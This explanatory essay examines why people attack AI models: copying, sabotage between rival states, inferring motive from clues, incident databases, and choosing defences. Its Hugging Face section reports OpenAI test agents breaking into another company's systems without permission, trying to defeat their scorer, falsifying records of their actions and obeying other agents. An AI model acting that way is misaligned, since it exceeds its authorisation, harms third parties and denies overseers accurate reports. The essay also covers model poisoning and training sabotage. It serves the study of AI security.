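Google summarises Gemini's reasoning before showing it to users, which makes the answers less useful for training but doesn't make anybody's model worse. Spoiled answers can go further than protection requires and leave a copier with a worse model than it had before copying, as they did in Savani's experiment. Still, a sensible copier would test the student model before releasing it and go back to the earlier version if the student was worse, so it might lose only the money and time it spent.

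Secrecy makes the owner's motive look more like sabotage. An owner who announces that it spoils answers gives copiers a reason to stay away. If the owner instead identifies a competitor's account and secretly feeds it bad data for three months, it has chosen to waste the competitor's time when it could have closed the account. The owner may still be trying to protect its model, though, because a copier who sees that an account has been closed can open another.

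Spoiling answers is hardest to defend when it harms people who never copied anything. An owner may mistake a customer with unusual questions for a copier and give him faulty code. The errors may also reach people who use a copied model without knowing where its training data came from. An owner who only wants to stop copying should want to avoid both harms, and withholding the detailed reasoning does this better than inserting errors into it, though it also makes the service less useful.

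### Sabotage between states

States might sabotage each other's models for strategic rather than commercial reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could stop any country from using AI to dominate the others. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

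Their argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It has roughly these steps:

1. If one state alone builds and controls superintelligence, it could threaten its rivals' survival. If it builds superintelligence and loses control, everyone's survival is at risk.
2. Rival states will therefore try to disable such a project before it succeeds.
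3. Disabling it is relatively easy, and protecting it is extremely hard.
4. A state that understands this will not try to build superintelligence alone.

A state trying to sabotage a rival's AI project might first use spies to find out what the project is doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly tamper with its data, weights or training, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. If covert sabotage fails, the state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

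Moving a project underground wouldn't protect it much, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. They estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage the project, and a rival could sabotage the site while it was being built.

MAIM resembles competitor sabotage because in both cases the rival's loss is a means to an end. But a company sabotages a competitor to get ahead, while a state acting on MAIM wants to keep anyone from getting too far ahead. The state would also rather not attack at all, because the threat works best if it never has to be carried out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doesn't count MAIM as a form of racing, since mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

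A state deciding whether to carry out the threat faces a calculation similar to a company's. It has reason to attack if

$$rD > k + eW$$

where *D* is the harm it expects if its rival succeeds, *r* is how much the attack reduces the chance of that, *k* is the cost of the attack, *e* is the chance that the attack leads to war and *W* is the harm from a war. To take invented numbers on an arbitrary scale, let *D* be 100, *r* be 0.3, *k* be 1 and *W* be 200. The state should attack if the chance of war is below 14.5%.

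If several states fear the same project, they also face a free-rider problem. Each benefits fully when another disables the project, so each would prefer to let another take the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a project is likely to be sabotaged if any rival finds it unacceptable. This is plausible if one rival has so much to lose that it would act alone, but less so if several medium-sized states are waiting for each other.

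#### Detection

A state can't stop a project it doesn't know about. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, and a breakthrough in training methods might not require a new building. If a rival found out too late, its threat would not work as a deterrent.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that spying on AI developers is fairly easy, because a single unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace messaging program could be enough. They also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They describe as speculative the idea that an AI system might one day do the inspections and report only whether a facility was following the rules, without revealing its secrets.

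Their answer about spying conflicts with another part of their strategy. They want developers to protect model weights much better so that terrorists can't steal them. Security strong enough to stop terrorists would probably also hinder a rival's spies, so the rival would know less about when to attack. Inspections could make up for the lost information, but only if states agreed to them.

#### Escalation

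*Against racing to AGI* objects that this kind of deterrence risks military escalation. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other quiet sabotage, states could threaten them only with missile attacks, a situation the paper considers dangerously unstable. In the invented example, if destroying the project with missiles raised the chance of war to 40%, the expected harm from war would be 80, far more than the 30 the state could gain. The state's threat would then be believable only if its leader misjudged the risk.

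Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to reduce this danger. States should make clear in advance which actions they would take and in what order, and improve their ability to attack with software so that they don't need missiles. They should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, just as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that both would remain vulnerable.

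These proposals would probably help, but two of them are difficult to combine. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage easier to hide. They also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack. A state that believes its training run failed by chance has no reason to fear its rival, so secret sabotage can delay a project but deters only if the victim eventually works out what happened. A state might also blame its rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate.

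#### Thresholds

Deterrence also requires some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Agreeing on this is harder for AI than for a missile launch, because developers improve their models gradually and can use the same chips to train a new model or run a shopping assistant. A state that attacked too early might destroy a harmless business, but the project might already have succeeded by the time the state was certain.

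Hendrycks and colleagues respond that inspections and other forms of openness would help states distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services. They don't say how capable a project would have to be before a rival should attack it, and they list defining such thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. A rival would learn more about a project through openness, but the two states could still disagree about whether the project was dangerous.

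#### Whether states already do this

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it saw no direct attacks on the most advanced AI models during 2025 from the state-backed hacking groups it tracks, though several used Gemini for other work. Google can't see everything that happens inside other companies. An absence of attacks wouldn't refute the claim, since successful deterrence would have the same result, but a simpler explanation is that no state yet believed its rival was close enough to superintelligence to justify the risk.

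A state that fears domination could instead steal its rival's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues put theft on the same step of their escalation ladder as covert attacks on training, but theft would let the state catch up without slowing its rival down. That might be enough if the state feared only falling behind. But if it feared that its rival would lose control of the system, it would have a reason to choose sabotage, because stealing a copy would mean that two states could lose control of it.

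## How motives are inferred, and how common each one is

Investigators infer why someone attacked a model by comparing the motives that could explain the attack. A clue helps only if it is more likely under one motive than another. If a shop's AI assistant gets 100,000 queries in a weekend, the number alone doesn't distinguish a curious customer from someone copying the model or a seller the shop expelled. The content of the queries is more useful, because someone copying the model would want varied questions, while a seller who only wanted to run up the shop's bill could send the same long question every time.

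### Clues and how they mislead

An attacker's choice of target can point to a grievance or a rivalry. Suppose a dozen shops rent the same recommendation model, and somebody floods only one with fake ratings. He probably cares about that shop in particular, but he may have picked it because only that shop let him open accounts without a phone number. The victim may also not be the intended target, because someone who poisons a public web page reaches every developer that collects it, including some he has never heard of.

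Timing is often better at ruling a motive out than at confirming one. In the ByteDance case, the attack came before the dismissal, so revenge for the dismissal can't have been the motive. Shops often update their models before busy periods, and updates can cause failures, so a model that fails on the first morning of a rival's sale may look suspicious without having been attacked.

Persistence suggests that the attacker wants more than an answer to a question. Someone who returns after every fix may be angry, or may enjoy each fix as a new puzzle. A prize can also keep a curious person going, and a program can keep sending queries long after its author has lost interest.

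Concealment shows that the attacker expects somebody to object, but it doesn't distinguish copying from sabotage or revenge. It is only weak evidence against protest, since protesters may publicise an attack and still hide their names. An open claim of responsibility can also misstate the motive. For example, a rival could ruin a shop's model and then post a manifesto about customers' privacy.

Benefiting from an attack is weak evidence of guilt, but preparing to benefit from it is stronger. If a rival had booked advertisements mentioning the failure before it happened, coincidence would be hard to believe. An investigator can also be wrong about which benefit the attacker wanted. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts to study how companies should report attacks on AI agents, describes an attacker who would gain nothing from the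 damage itself. This attacker targets a system only because its owner would have to file an incident report, which might disclose confidential information.

People's own explanations are direct evidence of motive, but they are easy to fake. Attackers tend to give respectable reasons, and victims have reputations to protect. Microsoft was probably right to blame Tay's posts on a coordinated attack, but that explanation also drew attention away from the bot's design. A statement is more believable if it harms the person who made it or was made privately before the attack.

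Internal records, such as emails, budgets and work orders, are usually the best evidence of motive, because the people who wrote them weren't writing for an investigator. A work order for "answers to train our assistant" would settle most doubts about copying. But one engineer's joke about killing off a competitor doesn't show why her company acted. Whoever releases the records also chooses which ones to include, and investigators outside the attacker's organisation seldom see any internal records without a court order.

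Investigators often have the model owner's logs, which show what an account did but not why. Logs can also be deleted before anyone needs them. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short when an attacker compromises a system gradually.

### Weighing a clue with numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a clue with what the investigator believed beforehand. The probability of a motive *m* after seeing evidence *e* is

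$$P(m \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid m)\,P(m)}{\sum_{k} P(e \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Here *P*(*m*), the prior, is the probability of the motive before considering the evidence, and *P*(*e* | *m*) is the probability of the evidence if that motive is the true one. The denominator sums over every motive under consideration.

Suppose a developer notices an account that sends a heavy stream of coding questions, all built from one template. The developer thinks that 90% of its accounts belong to ordinary users, 9% to copiers and 1% to saboteurs. It also thinks that 2% of ordinary users, 60% of copiers and 2% of saboteurs would produce this pattern. All these numbers are invented. In a group of 10,000 accounts, they work out as follows:

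| Explanation | Accounts | Chance of the pattern | Accounts that show it | Share of those accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 25% |
| Copying | 900 | 60% | 540 | 75% |
| Sabotage | 100 | 2% | 2 | 0.3% |

The account is probably copying the model. But if the developer closed all 722 accounts that show the pattern, 180 of them would belong to ordinary users.

The pattern lowers the probability of sabotage, but only because it raises the probability of copying. Ordinary users and saboteurs are equally likely to send such queries, so ordinary users still outnumber saboteurs 90 to 1. The developer would need different evidence to tell these two groups apart.

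A different prior can reverse the conclusion. If only 1% of accounts belonged to copiers and 98% to ordinary users, 196 ordinary accounts and 60 copiers would show the pattern. An account with the same queries would then have a 76% chance of belonging to an ordinary user and a 23% chance of belonging to a copier. If the account came from a reseller whose customers were copiers 30% of the time, with saboteurs still at 1%, the chance of copying would be 93%. Two investigators can therefore read the same logs correctly and disagree because one thought copying was more likely to begin with.

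More clues help if they are independent. Suppose the account also switches to the developer's newest model within a day, as Anthropic claims MiniMax did. If half of copiers and a tenth of other users do this, the chance of copying rises from 75% to about 94%. But the software used to send templated queries may select the newest model automatically. Ordinary users who send such queries would then switch as often as copiers do, and the second clue would add nothing.

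The 60% is hard to justify. The developer can estimate it only from copiers it has caught, and it may have caught them because their queries were so repetitive. The developer also can't infer a motive that isn't on its list. A researcher measuring the model's coding ability would send templated questions too, and the developer would probably mistake her for a copier.

### What surveys and databases count

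A count of past attacks by motive would provide a good prior. Nobody seems to have published such a count for attacks on models in general.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to find out what happens outside laboratories. It surveyed 139 people working with machine learning, asking whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, how likely an attack was in the next 12 months, and which kinds of attack mattered to them. It found that evasion and poisoning did occur, but concluded that these were less common than ordinary security incidents.

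In their survey, Grosse and colleagues didn't ask why attackers attacked. They did ask participants why they worried about particular attacks, and the reasons included leaks of business information and unreliable decisions. Those are the victims' concerns, though a reader could easily mistake them for attackers' motives. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it contains little about jailbreaks or the copying of chatbots.

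In *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024), Grosse and several of the same researchers combined published and newly collected reports into a database of 32 incidents and analysed the attackers' targets and goals. They said published accounts leave out too much about the company and its system for anyone to investigate the attackers' motives thoroughly.

MITRE, a US non-profit, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its case studies describe each attack step by step and name the attacker and the target where possible, but they have no separate field for motive. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) counts 31 case studies. The paper has since been updated with figures for July 2026, but its reference to the ATLAS site dates from 2024, so the current number may be higher.

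The AI Incident Database is much larger. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues report in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that it held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, and Bieringer and colleagues put the total above 1,500 by July. It covers accidents as well as attacks, including a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. Editors can tag an incident with the attacker's intent, but Krawczyk and colleagues say the tags are optional and most reports contain only basic facts.

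Researchers who analyse these collections tend to count attacks by target. Krawczyk and colleagues cite a study of 500 attacks in a dataset connected with ATLAS, which found that 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% the data and 11.2% the way the owner had deployed the system. These figures don't show how common each motive is, because a saboteur and a curious student could both target the data.

Sources disagree even on how many entries a database contains. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 incident reports on the public website of AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, while Bieringer and colleagues say it has over 1,500 entries.

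#### A form that asks whether, not why

Future databases may have the same gap. Bieringer and colleagues designed a standard form for reporting attacks on AI systems, which the European standards body ETSI has adopted as the basis for a standard. Its "Attacker's Intent" field records whether there is evidence that someone "purposely caused the incident" by targeting the system's security. In one sample answer, the attacker kept altering an input until it passed a security check. The answer would be "yes" for the student, the expelled seller and the rival shop, even though their motives differ.

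The field usefully separates attacks from accidents. Leaving out motive is also defensible. Bieringer and colleagues list identifying the attacker as an unsolved problem, and someone who doesn't know who attacked can usually only guess why. If the form required a motive, later researchers might count those guesses as facts. An optional motive field with a confidence rating and a quotation from the evidence would reduce that risk. One of the classification schemes in the AI Incident Database already lets editors record the technical causes of failures this way.

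#### Counts that don't add up

Some researchers and companies have counted attacks that suggest a particular motive, but in different units. Grosse and Ebert's 2025 survey counted people who tried to get past a refusal, Anthropic counted exchanges with suspected copiers, and Microsoft counted attempts by companies to plant instructions in assistants. One copier might send as many queries as a million curious people, so copying could be rare by number of attackers but common by number of queries.

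### Why known attacks are a biased sample

Researchers publish their attacks because publication is part of their job, while most other attackers have good reason to keep quiet, so the public record can give a very distorted picture of how common each motive is. Suppose there are 100 attacks, 40 from curiosity, 40 to copy a model and 20 to sabotage one. If half of the curiosity attacks become public, but only one in ten of the copying attacks and one in twenty of the sabotage attacks, the record will contain 20 curiosity attacks, 4 copying attacks and 1 sabotage attack. Curiosity would then account for 80% of known attacks but only 40% of all attacks.

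Victims also keep quiet. One person Grosse and colleagues invited to their survey refused because of confidentiality, and losing people like this makes attacks look rarer than they are. Nine others looked at the questionnaire and declined because they knew too little, hadn't come across the subject or thought it irrelevant to their field. Losing people who have never seen an attack makes attacks look more common.

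Pustozerova and colleagues warn that companies may under-report incidents to protect their intellectual property. They contrast this with European aviation, where the rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and avoid punishing the person who reports. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies when harm follows, so an intrusion that does no harm may leave no official record. Bieringer and colleagues' definition of an incident also requires harm.

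Failed sabotage is especially likely to be mistaken for a bug. Engineers check for faulty code and bad data first, and usually they are right to. If restoring an earlier version fixes the problem, they have little reason to keep looking for a culprit. Conversely, some reported attacks may have been bugs, since Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners didn't clearly separate attacks from accidental failures.

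Most of the databases that Bieringer and colleagues compared rely on news stories rather than reports from victims. A chatbot that insults people makes a better story than an account that copies a model by sending it ordinary questions for three months, so databases built this way probably overrepresent public embarrassments relative to model copying.

Many hostile attackers may never appear in an AI database because they don't attack the model. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer easier methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords. The expelled seller could take the shop's website offline without touching its model. A small number of revenge attacks on models is therefore poor evidence that few people want to hurt the companies that run them.

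### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The agents attacked servers rather than a model, but the case is unusually useful for studying motive because investigators could read the text in which the agents worked out what to do.

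OpenAI's first account, on 21 July, suggested a simple motive. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, a model couldn't solve a problem in the ExploitGym exercises and apparently targeted Hugging Face to look for an answer key. This was a reasonable inference from the target, since a company that hosts datasets is a natural place to look for answers.

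METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion in August. Roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer, the program that marked their attempts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

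An answer key would have been of limited use to the agents. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers without solving anything. But they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers, and they were trying to defeat that check. METR understands that OpenAI's version didn't include one.

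METR used AI to sort the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the exercise, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
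| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Agents had between three and four reasons on average. The main reason was the scorer for about 60% of agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR didn't check these classifications in detail and thought the two categories were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts to see how the scorer had marked them. OpenAI's early explanation was therefore incomplete rather than false.

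The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. An agent trying to pass its exercise could look for an answer key or try to understand the scorer. METR's finding corrects the account of what the agents were looking for, but it doesn't establish their motive.

#### What "motive" means for an AI agent

An agent can have a motive without having feelings. Saying that it wanted to pass can mean that it chose actions likely to result in a pass and changed them when they stopped working. We can then test for its motive as we would for a person's, by asking what would have made it stop.

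If the agents had found another way to fool the scorer, they might have left Hugging Face alone. METR's timeline gives this some support, because activity against the company fell sharply after the attack revealed little about the scorer. But many agents' runs also ended around then, which could explain much of the drop.

Researchers can in principle test an agent's motive more directly than a person's, by restarting the same agent, giving it a full description of the scorer and seeing whether it still attacks. METR couldn't do this with the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident.

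Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others, so wanting to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. One of them wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Some had concluded that they would probably fail anyway, so they may not have thought they were giving up much. The agents that joined because another agent gave them work resemble the freelancer a rival shop hires, except that nobody paid them. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain their obedience, but METR didn't investigate this.

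Training may also explain the attack itself. Understanding AI describes an episode on 8 May in which a model couldn't open files it needed for a spreadsheet task and began looking for a way around the restriction. A general tendency to get past whatever blocks a task would explain both that episode and the later attack, whereas an interest in ExploitGym's scorer would explain only the attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That question was outside the scope of METR's own investigation.

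Such a tendency would be a cause of the attack rather than the agents' reason for it. The expelled seller's upbringing might explain his temper, but he attacked this shop because it expelled him. With AI agents, a developer who wants to prevent another attack may care more about the cause, since removing one scorer would leave the tendency in place.

#### How far the recorded reasoning is evidence

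The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence of their motives for some of the same reasons a private diary would be. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but they didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. They also wrote things that counted against them, as when one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," meaning that its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face's systems.

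In every case METR saw of agents trying to falsify records, the agents mentioned in their reasoning fooling the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. Someone who saw only the attempts, without the reasoning, might infer that the agents were hiding from the staff.

But a model can write down a reason that had little influence on what it did. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help, only a broad hope of finding something useful. Some may have joined because so many others were joining, and come up with a reason to justify it. Such an agent could still appear in the table under "scorer".

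METR had far too much text to read, so its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that the model tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and couldn't rule out that the model had misrepresented some agents. About 7% of the transcripts also contained falsified actions, although all those METR found were small tests.

Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase the rest. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which means they did something they weren't supposed to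 do but doesn't explain why.

The agents' behaviour before the attack supports METR's conclusion better than the table does. For more than a day, most of their joint work had gone into ways of making illegitimate answers look legitimate, and they had discussed this in messages to each other. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work, so the scorer is more likely than an answer key to have been the main target, even if the AI misclassified many individual agents.

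## Whether an attacker's motive should matter to defenders and to the law

An owner can often stop an attack without knowing the reason for it. A shop that blocks fake accounts stops the student, the expelled seller and the rival alike. This suggests an argument that motive is irrelevant to defence:

1. A defence must hold against anyone who has a given capability, such as an ordinary account or a copy of the weights.
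2. What people are capable of doesn't depend on why they attack.
3. So an owner can ignore motives when choosing defences.

The argument holds for easy repairs. If changing one line of code would stop customers from reading each other's orders, the shop should change it, whoever might exploit the flaw. Ignoring motives is also safer when investigators are likely to misjudge them. But both premises have exceptions, and most defences take more work than changing one line of code.

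### Whether capability depends on motive

The second premise is true at any one moment, because a retouched photo fools the shop's model equally well whoever uploads it. Over several months, though, people with a reason to gain new capabilities can do so. A curious student might open 20 fake accounts in an evening and lose interest, while a rival that expects to win thousands of customers can pay people to open 20,000.

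An attacker's patience matters as well as their money. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined a contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. According to the 2023 slides for the paper, the winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A limit of 500 queries would have stopped the quicker team but not the slower one. Outside a contest, an attacker with a lasting grievance may be more willing to take that extra time than one who is only curious.

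### What a defence costs

No defence meets the standard set by the first premise. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker with enough resources will always succeed, so security measures can only raise the cost of attacking. These measures also have costs, so an owner has to decide which attackers are worth paying to stop.

For example, engineers can train a model to be robust, meaning hard to fool with altered inputs, but robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), work out when this is worthwhile. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is better if

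$$c_a\,p\,(A - z) > c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

Here *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* is how much lower the robust model's accuracy is, and *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks. An error on an attack causes a loss of *c*ₐ, and any other error causes a loss of *c*ₙ. The left side is the loss that robustness prevents, and the right side is the loss from the extra mistakes.

If all errors are equally harmful, the condition reduces to *pA* > *z*. When an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate. If a robust detector for counterfeit watches would be only 90% accurate, compared with 95% for the ordinary one, and all errors cost the shop the same, the shop should use it only if more than 5.3% of the photos are attacks. But if accepting a retouched photo of a counterfeit costs the shop 100 times as much as an ordinary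 mistake, one attack in about 1,800 photos is enough.

Motives affect both *p* and *c*ₐ. Counterfeiters have a constant reason to attack the watch detector, whereas hardly anyone would benefit from fooling a model that files the shop's old invoices. Raff and colleagues similarly expect fewer attacks on a model that a company uses only internally than on one that screens customers for fraud. They conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, partly because training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing. That conclusion depends on attacks staying rare. If counterfeiters learned that the shop's detector was easy to fool, more of them would try, and *p* would rise.

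*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that one defended image model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was never the best choice, however common attacks were. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how to count a model's errors. He thought an attacker's ability to find and repeat an error mattered more than the number of errors. But he also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either never present or always present.

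### Unrealistic attackers

Researchers who ignore what attackers want can end up defending against attackers who don't exist. In many of the papers Gilmer and colleagues reviewed, the attacker gets a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly, often because nobody is supposed to notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that somebody would have to attack in this way and found no compelling example.

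In a common story from those papers, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. If he wants the cars to crash, he can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past copyright software and keep it watchable, but his viewers won't mind odd cropping, so he has no reason to make his changes to the video invisible.

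Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken using only small changes to each pixel. When they changed the background freely but left the digit readable, they fooled the model every time. Drawing a random line across the picture usually worked within about six tries. The restriction to small pixel changes had excluded easy attacks that a real attacker would have had no reason to avoid.

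These examples are mostly about goals rather than motives. A defender may need to know only that the attacker wants the car to crash, not whether he hates the car company or works for its competitor. Motive is more useful when the defender has to estimate how likely an attack is.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers rarely made that estimate. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. 80% experimented on standard benchmarks, and 27% never mentioned cost. Only three gave a cost in dollars, according to Apruzzese and colleagues' slides. They propose judging how likely an attack is by comparing the attacker's benefit with the attacker's cost, then considering the damage and the price of a defence. The benefit depends on the motive. Ruining the shop's recommendations could bring the rival sales, but it's worth nothing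 to someone who wants to copy them. It could also bring the expelled seller satisfaction, which an estimate in money alone would leave out.

Research papers also often assume that attackers can alter more training data, or send more queries, than companies would normally allow. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) found this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could see or change their data and query their models. All six of the most studied kinds of attack were relevant in practice, but if outsiders could change only 1% of a company's data, most published poisoning attacks would be of limited use. The survey measured opportunities to attack rather than motives, so it can't show how many people would take them.

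Researchers still have good reason to study attackers who seem unrealistic. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should test models against attackers with perfect knowledge, even if companies sensibly deal with common threats first. An attack can also become practical when somebody finds a way to do it with fewer resources. Poisoning a large language model seemed to require controlling a fixed share of its training data until Souly's group planted backdoors with 250 documents.

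### Whether research has changed

Recent papers take this criticism seriously but draw different conclusions from it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) tests a detector in actual use. It concedes that real attackers might not compute gradients, which show how to change an input to fool a model most efficiently, but argues that they could instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best. If so, a defence against gradient attacks might also stop some cruder attackers, though they would probably need more attempts even without the defence.

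*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, is less supportive of such research. It considers gradient attacks impractical in that setting because outsiders can't see the model's weights and the detectors aren't built to answer their queries. It therefore regards most defences against them as resource-intensive, with little benefit. The two papers cover different systems, so both could be right. In 2025, Raff and colleagues were still calling for standard tests based on more realistic attackers.

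There is little evidence about the people who defend models. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a security background tended to worry more about attacks on models, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. The study had only 12 participants, some recruited at a conference in 2023, so the result could easily be a fluke.

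A more direct way to study attackers is to let them attack a decoy. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a network of decoy AI agents that the security company set up to watch how people probe and exploit them. Decoys could also provide clues to motive. If a shop ran one decoy with fake customer records and another that showed detailed reasoning, a thief would probably prefer the first, someone trying to copy the model would probably prefer the second, and a curious person might try both.

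### Matching measures to motives

Some measures make an attack harder, while others give people less reason to attack. The second kind works only if the owner is roughly right about the attacker's motive.

| Measure | Motive or attacker it is aimed at | Evidence | Who might carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties, test copies and a channel for reporting flaws | Curiosity | Many people take part in contests, but it isn't clear how many attacks on live systems this prevents | Anyone who wants the damage itself |
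| Charges and limits on queries | Copying for profit | Reasoning, plus one anonymous claim that safeguards against distillation delayed a Chinese developer | Copiers who need few answers or have many accounts |
| Asking for consent and paying for data | Protest and self-protection | Reasoning only | People who oppose AI altogether |
| Access controls | Insiders with any motive | Reasoning, consistent with the ByteDance allegations | Insiders who need the access for their work |
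| Attribution and penalties | Competitors seeking an advantage | Reasoning only | Companies beyond the reach of the courts |

Charging for queries can affect one attacker far more than another. Suppose the shop gives each customer 50 free queries a day and charges one cent for each query after that. A curious customer who asks 40 questions pays nothing, while someone who sends 100,000 in a day to copy the assistant pays about $1,000. That won't stop a company with a large budget, but it spoils the expelled seller's plan to run up the shop's bill, because he would now be paying for the queries himself.

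Access controls remove an opportunity without changing anyone's motive, so they work equally well against an engineer with a grievance and one bribed by a competitor. This helps when the owner can't tell which of the two it employs. Penalties work only if the attacker cares about them and somebody identifies him, and identifying him is often difficult. A competitor with a reputation and money has more to lose than an anonymous person who wants revenge.

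The strongest objection to all this is that owners will misjudge motives. If the shop mistook the expelled seller for a curious student and gave him a test copy, he could use it to rehearse his next attack. If it mistook the student for a thief and threatened to sue, the next person to find a flaw might tell strangers on the internet rather than the shop.

The objection is much more serious for decisions about individuals than for general policies. A charge for queries deters copiers even if the shop never identifies them. The shop can remove real customers' data from test copies of its model and offer the copies to everyone, without relaxing the protection of the live model. It can use motives to predict likely attacks and still fix a known flaw without waiting to find out who exploited it.

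### Intent, motive and criminal law

Courts usually care more about intent than about motive. If the student and the expelled seller both deliberately wreck the shop's recommendations, a court could hold both liable, even though only one of them wanted to hurt the shop. If liability depended on motive, anyone with an admirable reason could escape it. A prosecutor may still use motive as evidence of intent, since a grudge makes an accident less believable.

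The main American law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, even though his reason was improper, because he was allowed to use the database for his work.

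This makes the CFAA hard to apply to many attacks on models. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that many of these attacks, including poisoning and model stealing, don't violate access permissions in the traditional sense. Another part of the CFAA covers deliberately damaging a computer's data or programs without authorisation, which might suit poisoning better. But the expelled seller could still argue that the shop had invited the public to submit ratings.

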